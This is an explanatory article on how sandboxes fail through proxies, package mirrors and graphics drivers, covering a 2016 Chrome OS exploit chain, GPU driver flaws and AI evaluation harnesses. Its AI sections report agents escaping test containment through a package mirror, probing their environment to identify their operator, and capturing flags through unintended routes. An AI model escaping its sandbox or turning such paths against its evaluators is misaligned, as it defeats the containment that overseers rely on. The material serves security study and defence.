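# How sandboxes fail through their supporting components: proxies, drivers and the infrastructure of AI evaluations

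## What a sandbox is and why it depends on other components

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, devices, processes and networks a program can reach. People use sandboxes to run code they have no reason to trust. A browser runs the scripts of every web page its user opens, and a laboratory testing an AI model runs whatever commands the model writes. The sandbox should contain any damage, whether the code is hostile or merely faulty.

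Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone but its caller. He required that any program be unable to leak data once confined, even if confinement stops some programs from working. The developers of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, have a similar aim. Their design document *Sandbox* calls for "hard guarantees about what ultimately a piece of code can or cannot do", whatever its inputs, and assumes that the code inside is malicious almost from the moment it starts.

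The sandbox core is the mechanism that enforces the limits. Supporting components are software outside the core that the confined program must use to do its work. For example, a proxy makes network requests for a program that is not allowed to make them itself. A driver is code, usually running with kernel privileges, that operates a device for other programs. In several well-documented escapes, the core worked correctly and the program got out through a supporting component.

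### How browsers, containers and virtual machines confine code

An operating system runs each program as one or more processes, which request files, memory and network connections from the kernel, the most privileged code on the machine. These requests are called system calls. Browser sandboxes work at this boundary between processes and the kernel. Chromium puts the code that interprets web pages into separate processes called renderers and gives them very few privileges, because its developers consider it likely that attackers will take over some of them through the untrusted input they process. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes two layers of confinement on Linux. The first prevents access to most resources, and the second, seccomp-BPF, filters system calls to reduce the amount of kernel code an attacker can reach. As a result, most Chrome exploits need at least two flaws, one to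 run code in a confined process and another to get out of it, according to *Cleanly Escaping the Chrome Sandbox* (2020) by the security firm Theori.

A container gives a program its own view of the file system, the process list and the network, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel. Containers start quickly and use few resources, so they suit tests that run thousands of times. However, a flaw in the shared kernel can compromise all of them at once, as can mistakes in the software above it. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026) presents a set of escape exercises built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The exercises cover the kernel, the runtime that sets up each container, and the orchestration software that starts and arranges many of them.

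A virtual machine has its own kernel, running on simulated hardware. Code that takes over this kernel must still get past the hypervisor, the program that divides the physical machine among its guests. Designers often combine sandboxing methods. AISI runs each container of its escape exercises inside a hardened virtual machine, so that an agent that breaks out of the container remains cut off from real infrastructure. Chromium's developers warn that emulation and virtual machines do not by themselves provide security. A guest also has to use the simulated devices, which are themselves software.

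### Why confinement is never total

Lampson considered total isolation, under which a confined program can call no other program, but this is impractical for almost any real task. He replaced it with a rule that when a confined program calls another, the second must also be confined unless the user trusts it. Working systems end up trusting quite a few of these helper programs.

A web page's drawing commands have to reach a process that can use the graphics hardware, and its requests for images and text have to reach a process with network access. Windows ranks processes by privilege, using labels called integrity levels. As of Chromium 75, most renderers ran at the lowest level, the graphics process ran one level higher, and the network and main browser processes ran at medium, the level of most desktop applications. When a page draws or downloads something, a less privileged process therefore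 sends data to a more privileged one.

Programs in containers often need to look up network names and install software packages. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. They blocked the agents' outside connections by default but made exceptions for the Ubuntu and Python package repositories and for the tools that build V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine. Without access to the V8 build tools, an agent could not compile some of the programs it was supposed to study.

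Even under tighter network rules, a sandbox can reveal information through the connections it still allows. In an AISI test, researchers cut all external network access except internal proxies to language models and asked an agent to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified the organisation, inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of the cloud infrastructure. Some of the clues were domain names in network settings and security certificates that the permitted connections needed.

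### One request, from the inside to the outside

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which an AI agent receives two compiled versions of a program, one from before a security fix and one from after, and has to find and exploit the flaw. The agent works in containers that have no external connection. Squid, a widely used proxy, runs beside them, and only the proxy is attached to an outside network. To get a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software, the agent would have to go through the proxy.

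1. The package installer runs in the container with the agent's privileges. It sends its request to the proxy, since the container has no other route out.
2. The proxy reads the requested destination and compares it with an allowlist, a list of the only permitted destinations. This one contains the interfaces of the AI models, PyPI, and the official Ubuntu and Debian repositories.
3. The proxy opens a connection of its own to PyPI. Privilege changes here: a request that untrusted code composed now leaves from a machine that has access to the internet.
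4. PyPI answers the proxy, and the proxy passes the answer back to the container.

The layout of the network limits the program inside the container, but the limit past the proxy depends on the proxy's code and settings being correct. That code has to interpret text written by the program it restrains.

Chromium's sandbox on Windows handles files in much the same way. When a renderer tries to open a file, the sandbox library intercepts the call and forwards it to the broker, a privileged process that supervises the confined ones. The broker checks the call against a policy, carries it out if allowed, and returns the result. Chromium's developers stress that the interception is there for compatibility and provides no security, because malicious code can skip it. Security depends on the restrictions Windows places on the renderer and on the broker's policy check.

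The trusted computing base is all the code whose failure would break the confinement. "Trusted" means only that the confinement depends on the code, whether or not anyone designed it as a security barrier. In CyberBinGym the trusted computing base includes the kernel, the container runtime and Squid. In Chromium it includes the broker, and on Windows other software can add to it without any decision by the browser's developers. Some anti-malware products inject their own code into every process, including sandboxed ones, and the Chromium project warns that this code can in the worst case create a back door.

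### The confused deputy

A component in the trusted computing base can let an attacker out of the sandbox without being compromised itself. The standard example is from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident some years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler collected statistics on how customers used the programming language, and the staff let it write anywhere in that directory so that it could write its statistics file. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write there, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead and let it overwrite the bills.

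Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found none adequate. The compiler could refuse file names in the system directory, but some users had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse only the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and staff would have to change the compiler whenever they added one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its caller and its own licence, and had no way to state which one it was using for a given file.

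A confused deputy is a privileged program that a caller induces to use its own authority for something the caller may not do. Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and could only give a capability they already held.

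Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is the same error on a network. Many servers fetch link previews, images or software packages for their callers. SSRF is a flaw that lets a caller choose where such a server sends its requests. The requests come from the server's position in the network and sometimes carry its credentials. Usually the attacker is on the internet and uses a public server to reach a company's internal machines. Code inside a sandbox can use the same flaw in the opposite direction, to reach machines outside the sandbox.

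### A rule that holds and a path that exists

An administrator might let a confined container open connections to a package mirror but not to the internet. A package mirror is an internal server that fetches, stores and hands out software packages so that its clients don't need to contact public registries. To fetch those packages, the mirror itself is allowed to connect to the internet.

A test of the rule on A succeeds because every attempt by A to contact the internet directly fails. But the two permissions together form the chain A → M → I, a transitive path, which is a route to a forbidden destination through a permitted service. The administrator controlled a relation, the set of permitted single steps, but what A can reach depends on the relation's transitive closure, the set of all pairs connected by some chain of permitted steps. The closure contains the pair (A, I) even though the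 relation does not.

Whether A can reach the internet through this chain depends on how much control A has over M. In normal use, A names a package and M's settings determine where M looks for it. If M has an SSRF flaw, A can choose the address and make M send requests to places its owners never intended. If a flaw lets A run code on M, A can use every connection and credential that M has. The firewall rule on A is the same in all three cases, so inspecting it does not reveal which one applies.

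OpenAI used the same vocabulary in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), after agents under test reached the internet through the company's package mirror. The company wrote that the workloads had no direct internet access, but that this was not enough when they could exploit shared services and other systems that "may provide transitive paths outside the intended environment".

### The parts of an AI evaluation harness

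An evaluation harness is the software and machines that give an AI model its task and tools, run its actions and score the result. The model usually runs on separate servers and produces text, some of which is commands. A program called the agent loop sends the task to the model, has the commands run in a container or virtual machine, and returns their output to the model. This repeats until the work ends or the budget runs out.

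*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (AISI, 2025) describes how AISI's evaluation framework, Inspect, keeps the agent loop outside the sandbox and sends commands in. This separation only partly protects the loop from the code it starts, because the loop must read what that code prints. AISI lists injection attacks on Inspect's own code by an agent inside the sandbox as a possible future risk.

Cyber evaluations add a target machine. In ExploitGym, the target runs the vulnerable software and holds a flag, a secret string that the agent can read only by executing code with privileges it should not have. A controller resets the target on request. The scorer compares the submitted flag with the real one, and a second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to judge whether the first agent used the intended vulnerability. A proxy or package mirror connects the agent's container to the outside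 resources the task needs. Wang and colleagues restricted that connection for security and to prevent agents from looking up answers on the web. An agent that gets past the proxy may therefore also score higher.

AISI sorts isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the host computer, and which networks the agent can reach. Strengthening isolation on one axis does not strengthen it on the others. Running the container inside a virtual machine protects the host better, but has no effect on a mirror with internet access that the agent is allowed to contact.

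Laboratories often run these tests with some safeguards off. Companies that sell access to AI models use separate filters, called classifiers, to block dangerous requests, and a test with the filters on would mostly measure the filters. Wang and colleagues checked this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Under the default filters, 88.2% of runs ended before the agent made a single tool call, and none of the rest got beyond reconnaissance. Without the filters, the same model solved 120 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI says it leaves out its production classifiers for the same reason, to estimate the most that a model can do. Removing the filters doesn't remove refusals that a model learned in training, and GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks.

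With the classifiers gone, containment depends more on the sandbox and its supporting components, and the agents inside are good at finding routes that nobody assigned to them. GPT-5.5 captured the flag in 210 ExploitGym tasks, 90 of them without using the intended vulnerability. In those 90, it exploited other flaws in the target software, which it had permission to attack. Wijayadi and colleagues warn that an agent can use the same skill against the evaluation environment, and they read the agents' records by hand to reject any flag obtained that way.

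## Chrome OS, 2016: a local web proxy and a one-byte error in a DNS library

In September 2016 a researcher using the pseudonym Gzob Qq showed Google how a web page could take full control of a computer running Chrome OS, the company's laptop operating system built around the Chrome browser. The attack bypassed the browser's sandbox through a small web proxy in the operating system's network manager, and it kept control after a restart. The researcher describes the attack in *Chrome OS exploit* (2016), a guest post on the blog of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team.

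### Why the network manager contained a proxy

According to Chromium's documentation, the network manager, shill, routes traffic through the right network interface, supports virtual private networks and tries to diagnose connection problems. A laptop may have Wi-Fi and mobile connections at the same time, and a program sometimes needs to fetch a page through a specific one. Shill's proxy made this possible because each copy of it used a single interface and name server.

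According to a source code comment (Chromium, 2012), one planned use of the proxy was portal detection, which checks whether a network, such as a hotel's, blocks traffic until the user logs in. The developers expected few users and had the proxy serve one client at a time. When they later deleted it from Chromium's *shill* repository, they described the code as "unused for a long time", but shill had kept starting a copy for each new network connection.

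The proxy listened on a varying port at the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. It served any program that connected, without checking which one it was. Because the proxy was part of shill, it ran as root, the account with full control over the system.

### How a web page reached the proxy

Listening on the loopback address blocks connections from other computers, but web pages can still reach the proxy because the browser runs their JavaScript on the user's own machine and makes network connections for them.

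Gzob Qq's attack needed a malformed host name, and there was no obvious way to make Chrome put one in an ordinary web request. The researcher instead used WebRTC, a browser feature for live audio and video. WebRTC can relay traffic through a server using a protocol called TURN, and the page supplies the server's address and a username. The attacking page gave a port on the user's machine as the server and put text resembling a web request in the username.

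A strict web proxy would have rejected TURN messages because they are binary, but Shill's proxy was very tolerant of malformed input and picked the request out of the surrounding data. The proxy's port number varied, but the page could find it by trying local ports and measuring how long each connection took.

The browser was a confused deputy in this exchange because it could connect to local services, and the page controlled where it connected and what it sent. The attack also resembles SSRF, with the browser in place of the server.

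The same route can exist on any computer where a privileged service accepts local connections from any program. A browser makes local connections on behalf of untrusted web pages, which developers can easily overlook when they treat local callers as trusted. Whether a page can exploit the service depends on how much of the message it controls and how much unexpected data the service accepts. Here the page could exploit the service by controlling one text field in a binary message.

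### A buffer one byte too short

To connect to a website, the proxy first had to look up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. It used c-ares, an open-source library, for this. The flaw was in the code that builds the query. c-ares' *ares_create_query single byte out of buffer write* (2016) is the official advisory for the flaw, which is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2016-5180.

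A DNS query doesn't contain the dots in a name. The library splits the name at the dots into parts called labels, and writes each label after a byte that gives its length. If the name ends with a dot, it has as many dots as labels, so the labels and their length bytes take up as many bytes as the name has characters. If it doesn't, they need one more. The library therefore checked the last character to decide whether to allow for an extra byte.

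The rule fails for escaped dots. A backslash before a dot makes the dot an ordinary character in a label instead of a separator. The code that wrote the query handled this correctly, but the code that calculated the buffer's size treated any final dot as a separator and didn't add the extra byte. The advisory's example is the name "hello" with an escaped dot at the end. The table leaves out the fixed parts of the query and counts the escaped dot as one character.

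| Name | Label stored | Characters counted | Byte added | Space reserved | Space needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `hello` | hello | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| `hello.` | hello | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| `hello\.` | hello. | 6 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The buffer was one byte too short, so the last byte of the query was written just past the buffer's end. The attacker could write only this one byte, in a fixed place. Its value was nearly always 1, because a query ends with its class field, which is rarely set to anything else.

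The error was older than c-ares, which Daniel Stenberg, one of its maintainers, created in October 2003 from an earlier project that already had the flaw. Stenberg (2016) recounts in *A single byte write opened a root execution exploit* that the security team at the Linux company Red Hat rated the impact only "Moderate". He listed every release from 1.0.0 to 1.11.0 as affected.

### Why one byte was enough

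Programs get memory from an allocator, which divides it into chunks and records each chunk's size in a header in front of the chunk. The byte after the DNS buffer was therefore the lowest byte of the next chunk's recorded size.

Gzob Qq used earlier connections to the proxy to arrange shill's memory so that the next chunk was a free one of 1,328 bytes. The overflow changed that chunk's recorded size to 1,280. The allocator also stores a free chunk's size in the chunk after it, and that copy was still 1,328. Shill then reused part of the free space. When it later released the chunk with the outdated copy, the allocator merged that chunk with the 1,328 bytes before it, including the part in use.

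The allocator could now hand out memory that another part of the program was still using, and the attacker could read and change data there by sending more requests. In a simplified explanation, Stenberg attributes the damage to a flag stored in the same byte, but in Project Zero's more detailed account, the flags kept their values and only the size changed. Chris Evans had already demonstrated the technique in 2014.

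The attacker needed two more steps to gain root access. Operating systems place code and data at random addresses so that attackers can't predict where anything is. The overlapping memory let the attacker read two addresses and work out the rest. The attacker then overwrote the record of a task that shill was due to run, replacing it with a command of their choice.

The sequence took six connections and was hard to make reliable, partly because the proxy limited the number and size of the headers it accepted. Shill's separation from the browser helped, because if a failed attempt crashed shill, the browser kept running and the system restarted shill automatically. The exploit also crashed shill on purpose at the beginning to get a clean memory layout.

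### The defences that the attack never touched

An attacker who starts from a web page would usually have to take over the renderer, then the main browser process, and then use another flaw to become root on Chrome OS. Gzob Qq did it in one step, from JavaScript that the renderer ran normally. The attack didn't defeat the renderer's isolation or its system-call filter, take over the browser process, or use a kernel flaw.

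The browser contributed because its TURN code let a page send a nearly arbitrary username to a local port. This code provided a feature for web pages and did not enforce the sandbox. A review of the sandbox core alone would have found nothing to fix. Shill was in the browser's trusted computing base because a page could reach it and it ran as root.

### How control survived a restart

Root access alone would have lasted only until the next restart. Chrome OS uses verified boot, in which a bootloader in read-only memory checks the kernel, and the kernel checks each block it reads from the system partition. If an attacker adds a program to that partition, the altered blocks will fail the check. However, Chrome OS also has to keep logs, settings and caches, which change all the time. It stores these on a separate "stateful" partition, where an attacker with root access can make lasting changes.

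The attack used symbolic links, files that redirect any program opening them to another location. During start-up, a job running as root saved information about the machine to a file on the stateful partition. The attacker replaced this file with a link, so the job wrote to the link's target instead. The attacker also controlled what the job wrote, because the information came from a cache on the same partition.

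The job created a configuration file for modprobe, the program that loads extra kernel modules. These files can contain commands, and modprobe ignored any lines it could not interpret. More links made the system call modprobe late in start-up, and it ran the attacker's command as root. Verified boot worked correctly throughout, because the attacker had changed only data that it didn't cover. The start-up job was a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler.

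George Hotz had used links and the same logging script in an earlier attack on Chrome OS. He won $150,000 for a persistent exploit at Google's Pwnium competition in 2014, according to SecurityWeek. Google then changed the script so that it no longer followed links. Gzob Qq found a different start-up job that saved the script's output to a file and still followed links.

### Which repairs removed more than this bug

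Gzob Qq reported the library flaw on 22 September 2016, and the c-ares project released a corrected version a week later. Google published its *Stable Channel Update for Chrome OS* (2016) on 30 September. In it, Ketaki Deshpande announced a reward of $100,000 and described an attack that worked from a web page even in guest mode, which lets people use the computer without an account. She said more hardening would follow. By December Google had corrected its copy of c-ares, removed the proxy, restricted TURN and made four changes to how the system handled links.

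The fix to c-ares stopped this attack, but on its own it would have left the proxy passing input from web pages to code running as root, where another bug could have had the same result. Better testing would probably have caught the c-ares bug. Böck (2016), replying to the advisory on a security mailing list, wrote that a fuzzer, a tool that runs a function on large numbers of generated inputs, needed only a few seconds to find it. Fuzzing is worth doing for any code that reads untrusted input, but it can't show that no flaws remain.

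The change to TURN also protected local services other than shill, because JavaScript could no longer send an arbitrary username to any local port. However, a different browser feature that let web pages send enough text of their choosing could open another channel to local services.

Deleting the proxy did the most to prevent a repeat. It removed every flaw in the proxy's code, including undiscovered ones, and closed the path through that port from a web page to shill's DNS code. No one lost a feature, because nobody used the proxy. Developers can't delete a component that the confined program needs, such as the graphics drivers that other attackers of Chrome OS have targeted or the package mirror in OpenAI's evaluations.

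Reducing shill's privileges would have limited the damage from any flaw in it, but Gzob Qq did not list this among the repairs. Chromium's *Sandboxing ChromeOS system services* explains that developers try to run each service under its own account instead of as root. A later start-up script from Google runs shill under a separate account inside minijail, a tool that confines system services. According to Chromium's change log, this work dates to about 2018.

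With this arrangement, an attacker who takes over shill doesn't automatically get root. But they are still outside the browser's sandbox, and Google let shill keep several powerful rights, including those to administer the network and change user IDs. Lower privileges limit the damage from a break-in but don't stop a web page from reaching the service.

Developers first fixed link handling in individual scripts and later took a more general approach. Chromium's *Hardening against malicious stateful data* proposes blocking the system from following any links on the stateful partition. Legitimate uses of links there were rare, so Chromium chose to enforce the rule in the kernel. A developer explained the purpose in an October 2016 message to a kernel mailing list archived by Openwall (2016). To keep control of a system after a restart, an attacker must first get a file written to a useful place,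 and then needs a program that reads the file and does something harmful. Blocking links makes the first step harder, whichever script the attacker tries to misuse.

Google paid the same researcher another $100,000 a year later. TechTarget's *Google bug bounty pays $100,000 for Chrome OS exploit* reports that the new chain, submitted on 18 September 2017, combined five flaws and again gave persistent root access. One of that year's flaws, in how a recovery feature handled links, could let malicious code with root privileges establish persistence, according to FortiGuard's *Google Chrome CVE-2017-15405 Race Condition Vulnerability*. The 2016 repairs had therefore not eliminated attacks through links. In their hardening plan, the Chromium developers acknowledge that the wider problem has "no comprehensive solution" because users expect their data and settings to survive a restart.

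## Graphics drivers and the browser sandbox

Google could delete shill's proxy because nobody used it, but a browser needs graphics. Web pages draw maps, games and video effects with the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. The chip's maker usually writes the software that operates it, and part of that software runs in the kernel. A browser that uses the GPU therefore lets untrusted pages send work to privileged code that the browser's developers did not write.

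### From a web page to the kernel driver

Web pages reach the GPU through two programming interfaces. WebGL is the web version of an older graphics standard, OpenGL. WebGPU is newer and gives pages the features of current graphics systems such as Vulkan, Metal and Direct3D, including general computation. With either one, the renderer sends its commands to a separate GPU process instead of operating the GPU itself.

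A WebGL call starts in the page's JavaScript. According to the security research blog qriousec, it passes through Blink, the part of Chromium that interprets web pages, and then through the command buffer, a shared-memory channel between the renderer and the GPU process. In the GPU process, a library called ANGLE checks the command and translates it for the machine's graphics system. Another library, the chip maker's user-mode driver, converts the result into instructions for the chip, and the kernel driver delivers them to the hardware.

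WebGPU calls take the same route, with the Dawn library in place of ANGLE. In 2022, when web developers first got to try WebGPU, Chrome's offensive security team began to study this path as an attacker would. *WebGPU Technical Report*, by team members tiszka, bookholt and mattdr (their user names), explains that one half of Dawn packs the call into a message in the renderer, and the other half unpacks and checks it in the GPU process.

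| Step | WebGL | WebGPU | Where the code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the call | Blink | Blink and one half of Dawn | Renderer |
| Pass it on | Command buffer | Command buffer | Memory shared by both processes |
| Check and translate it | ANGLE | The other half of Dawn | GPU process |
| Convert it for the chip | User-mode driver | User-mode driver | GPU process |
| Operate the chip | Kernel driver | Kernel driver | Kernel |

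Pages also send programs, called shaders, for the GPU to run. ANGLE translates WebGL shaders into an intermediate language, and a compiler called Tint does the same for WebGPU. The user-mode driver then compiles the result into machine code. A page can therefore send its own code through two compilers, both in the GPU process. The chip makers' driver compilers are often closed source, and the companies keep adding optimisations.

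A page also influences when the GPU process frees memory. Each WebGPU object in JavaScript has a counterpart in the GPU process, and when the browser discards the JavaScript object, it releases its reference to the counterpart. This can expose a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program frees memory but later uses an old pointer to it, when the memory may already hold something else. An attacker doesn't have to take over the renderer to trigger the flaw, because pages create and discard objects all the time.

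### Why the GPU process has more privileges than the renderer

Chromium's *Why Graphics?* gives four reasons why attackers are interested in the GPU process. The process must communicate with the kernel driver, which limits how tightly Chromium's developers can confine it. Web pages can reach many of its features by default. It handles complex data mostly in C++, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. It also loads the hardware makers' code into its own memory, so any flaw in that code affects the GPU process too.

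How tightly the GPU process is confined depends on the operating system. Mark Brand of Project Zero wrote in 2018 that on Windows it had a higher integrity level than a renderer and could reach much more of the kernel. On a typical Linux desktop its sandbox was very weak, because the process needed access to X11, the system that puts windows on the screen. On Android it had no sandbox as of 2023, according to tiszka and colleagues.

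Chromium's developers have a guideline called the Rule of Two, under which code may combine at most two of three hazards: untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privilege. As tiszka and colleagues pointed out, ANGLE's shader translator and Tint broke this rule on Android, where they parsed shaders from web pages in an unconfined process.

### An integer overflow in Intel's kernel driver, 2013

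In 2012 a researcher using the pseudonym Pinkie Pie needed six flaws to break out of Chrome's sandbox, according to Chromium Blog's *Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012). In March 2013 he submitted a chain of Chrome OS flaws to Google's Pwnium 3 competition. His exploit was unreliable and demonstrated only one of the flaws, according to a press report reposted by MajorGeeks, so it did not prove that the whole chain worked.

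Two of the flaws concerned graphics. One was an overflow in the GPU process, but Google said little about it. The other, CVE-2013-0913, was in i915, the Linux kernel's driver for Intel GPUs. *CVE-2013-0913 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes an integer overflow in the code that programs use to submit batches of commands to the GPU.

An integer overflow happens when a number grows too large for the space that holds it. A 32-bit counter can count up to 4,294,967,295, and adding one more returns it to zero. The i915 driver used a counter to decide how much memory to allocate for part of a program's request. If the program asked for enough items, the counter wrapped round to a small number, so the driver allocated a small buffer and wrote past its end. The c-ares bug was similar, but it gave an attacker control of an ordinary program running as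 root, whereas i915 was part of the kernel.

The NVD entry describes the attackers as "local users", meaning people who can already run a program on the machine. A browser's GPU process is a local program that handles graphics for whichever website the user has open. An attacker could use the first flaw to take control of the GPU process and the second to get from there into the kernel. The kernel enforces Chrome's sandbox on Linux, so an attacker who controls the kernel can switch off the sandbox without finding a flaw in it.

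A developer submitted a patch for i915 to the Linux project on 11 March, and Google updated Chrome OS four days later. The flaw affected Linux kernels up to version 3.8.3, so other Linux systems needed the patch as well.

### SwiftShader, the replacement for bad drivers

Chrome keeps a list of graphics drivers that are too faulty to use. On computers with those drivers, it can switch to SwiftShader, a program that imitates a GPU on the CPU, bypassing the hardware maker's driver. But in 2018 Brand showed that a web page could take over the GPU process through SwiftShader without first compromising the renderer.

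Few users' browsers would normally run SwiftShader, but a page could force Chrome to switch to it. Chrome changed to software rendering if the GPU process crashed more than four times, and Brand found it quite simple to crash that process from WebGL. Chrome's developers had written this rule to keep graphics working on unreliable hardware, but it also let an attacker choose which code would process their commands.

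Brand combined two flaws. The first was imprecise arithmetic during an image copy, which made SwiftShader read beyond the end of the source image and return the extra data to the page, revealing the memory addresses needed for the attack. The second was an overflow in a reference count, which records how many parts of a program are using an object. When the count wrapped round to zero, SwiftShader freed an object that was still in use. By controlling what replaced it, Brand could read and change the GPU process's memory and then run his own code there.

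WebGL commands passed through checks in the renderer, the command buffer and ANGLE before they reached SwiftShader. These checks restricted the size and content of the data so much that Brand said the most frustrating part of the work was finding a suitable replacement for the freed object. They made the attack harder but couldn't stop it, because they tested whether a command was valid, and the flaws were in how SwiftShader carried out valid commands.

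SwiftShader also contains a compiler of its own, and tiszka and colleagues found an integer overflow there in 2023. To save time, the compiler merged several reservations of temporary memory into one. It added up their sizes in a 32-bit number, so it actually reserved

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) mod 2³²

bytes. If the sizes came to 4,294,967,312 bytes, for example, the compiler would reserve 16. The compiled shader would then read and write outside its reserved memory.

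Chrome's developers made ANGLE reject shaders with oversized variables, as they had for similar bugs before, but left the incorrect addition in SwiftShader. The security team thought this was risky because it blocked only one way of reaching the error. WebGPU had already opened another through Tint, which would need its own fix. Tint happened to fill new variables with zeros, and this made the bug too slow to trigger conveniently. WebGPU also lets a page request the software fallback without having to crash anything, and the team encouraged the developers to consider putting this option behind a runtime flag.

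Outside researchers and vendors sometimes disagree about whether such bugs matter. In October 2024, the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that collects vulnerability reports and passes them to vendors, reported a memory error in SwiftShader that web pages could reach through WebGPU. It said an attacker could use the error to run code in the GPU process. The vendor replied that the error had no security impact and maintained that position. The programme published the case in August 2025, with no fix available. No one has publicly tied the error to a real attack.

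### Graphics flaws exploited in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have used graphics flaws against real users too. In July 2025 Google fixed CVE-2025-6558, which The Hacker News (2025) described as a failure to validate untrusted input in ANGLE and Chrome's GPU code. Singapore's cybersecurity agency warned in *High Severity Zero-Day Vulnerability in Google Chrome* (2025) that a web page could use it to run code in the GPU process and escape the sandbox.

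In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) of Google's threat intelligence group add that the attack targeted the user-mode driver for Mali, a family of GPUs common in phones. Chrome should have rejected a sequence of calls but passed it to the driver, which then wrote outside its buffer. Chrome's developers treat the drivers' interfaces as unsafe and rely on their own checks to keep bad input out, so one missing check left the driver's flaws exposed.

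Another attack used CVE-2025-27038, a use-after-free in the user-mode driver for Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs. Charrier and colleagues observed attackers combining it with two other flaws. The attackers took over the renderer with one flaw, used the Adreno flaw to run code in the GPU process, and had a third flaw available in Qualcomm's kernel driver. This follows the route in the table above, from the renderer down to the kernel.

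These attacks were part of a wider pattern. According to Charrier and colleagues, all the browser sandbox escapes discovered in 2025 exploited components of the operating system or hardware, and none was generic to the browser sandbox. These categories overlap, though. One escape they attribute to Windows depended on Chrome's own messaging code, which failed to check for special values that Windows uses in place of ordinary references to resources.

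The team counted 90 zero-days in all products in 2025. Mobile operating systems accounted for 15, up from 9 in 2024 but down from 17 in 2023. The team sorted flaws by product and maker, so the tally gives no share for graphics drivers. The total also excludes undetected attacks, and a single attack that chains three flaws adds three to it. Browsers' share fell below 10%, which the team attributes both to better defences and to attackers becoming harder to observe.

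In 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in Dawn itself. Google fixed the use-after-free, CVE-2026-5281, on 31 March and confirmed that an exploit existed in the wild but gave no details of the attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploited Zero-Day Among 21 Vulnerabilities Patched in Chrome*. According to the US government's catalogue entry, reproduced in cyber.trackr.live's *CVE-2026-5281*, the attacker must already have compromised the renderer. Exploiting this flaw was therefore the second stage of an attack, whereas Brand's attack started directly from a page.

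The person who reported CVE-2026-5281 had also found two more use-after-free flaws in Dawn and an overflow in WebGL. Google fixed all four within nine days, according to Help Net Security's *Google fixes Chrome zero-day with in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-5281)* (2026).

In 2023, tiszka and colleagues warned that Dawn's design was prone to this class of error. Some of its objects kept plain pointers to other objects on the assumption that something else would keep them alive. A code comment stated this assumption about textures, and a developer apparently extended it to buffers, for which it did not always hold. The fix was to make the list count as a user of each buffer. Google hasn't published enough about the 2026 flaws to show whether they came from the same practice.

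Critical graphics flaws kept appearing through the year. Mondoo's *CHROME 2026 03 03* (2026), which reproduces Google's release note, lists one in ANGLE and one in code for PowerVR, another family of mobile GPUs, with rewards of $33,000 and $32,000. The July edition of Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 370 security fixes, including one for a critical validation flaw in Dawn. The September edition lists 230, including fixes for two critical use-after-free flaws in WebGL. These totals count flaws that people found and fixed, so they can rise because more people are looking.

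Finding these flaws has also become easier. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* (2026) describes a chain of five flaws, three in the renderer and two in the GPU process, that a security company's three-person team built in about three months of part-time work. The team used the AI systems Gemini, Claude and Codex for most of the work, though people still chose the direction and checked the results. The member who found the flaws had almost no earlier experience with browsers. By the team's own estimate, a top security firm would previously have needed six months to a year of full-time work.

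### A socket feature that Chrome never used

An attacker who controls the renderer can also attack the kernel directly, without going through the GPU process or a graphics driver. In June 2025 a researcher at Google Project Zero found a flaw in Linux, CVE-2025-38236, and built an exploit that took control of the kernel this way.

The flaw was in UNIX domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. In 2021 Linux's developers added an option to send an "out-of-band" byte that the receiver can read ahead of the rest. Almost nothing except Oracle's products used the option, and Chrome did not. Linux still enabled it by default whenever the sockets were enabled, and until December 2024 people who built their own kernels had no setting to leave it out.

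Chrome's system-call filter let renderers send and receive on these sockets. A program requests the out-of-band option by setting a flag in the send or receive call, and the filter did not check the flags. Chrome's developers had therefore unintentionally exposed the option to every renderer.

The bug came from an earlier fix. Each socket keeps a queue of messages and a separate pointer to the current out-of-band byte. After a program had read such a byte, an empty message stayed in the queue, which could disrupt later reads. In mid-2024 developers changed the kernel to skip the empty message, which introduced two use-after-free flaws. They quickly fixed the first, but the corrected code still did not handle two empty messages in a row. When that happened, the kernel could free a message and keep the pointer to it.

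Google's automated fuzzer found the first flaw, which took six system calls to trigger, in about two months. The researcher found the second, which took eight, by reading the code. The two extra calls matter because the odds of producing a sequence at random fall exponentially with its length. If a fuzzer had a one in 50 chance of picking the right call at each step, two more steps would make success 2,500 times less likely. Real fuzzers do better than chance, but long sequences remain hard for them.

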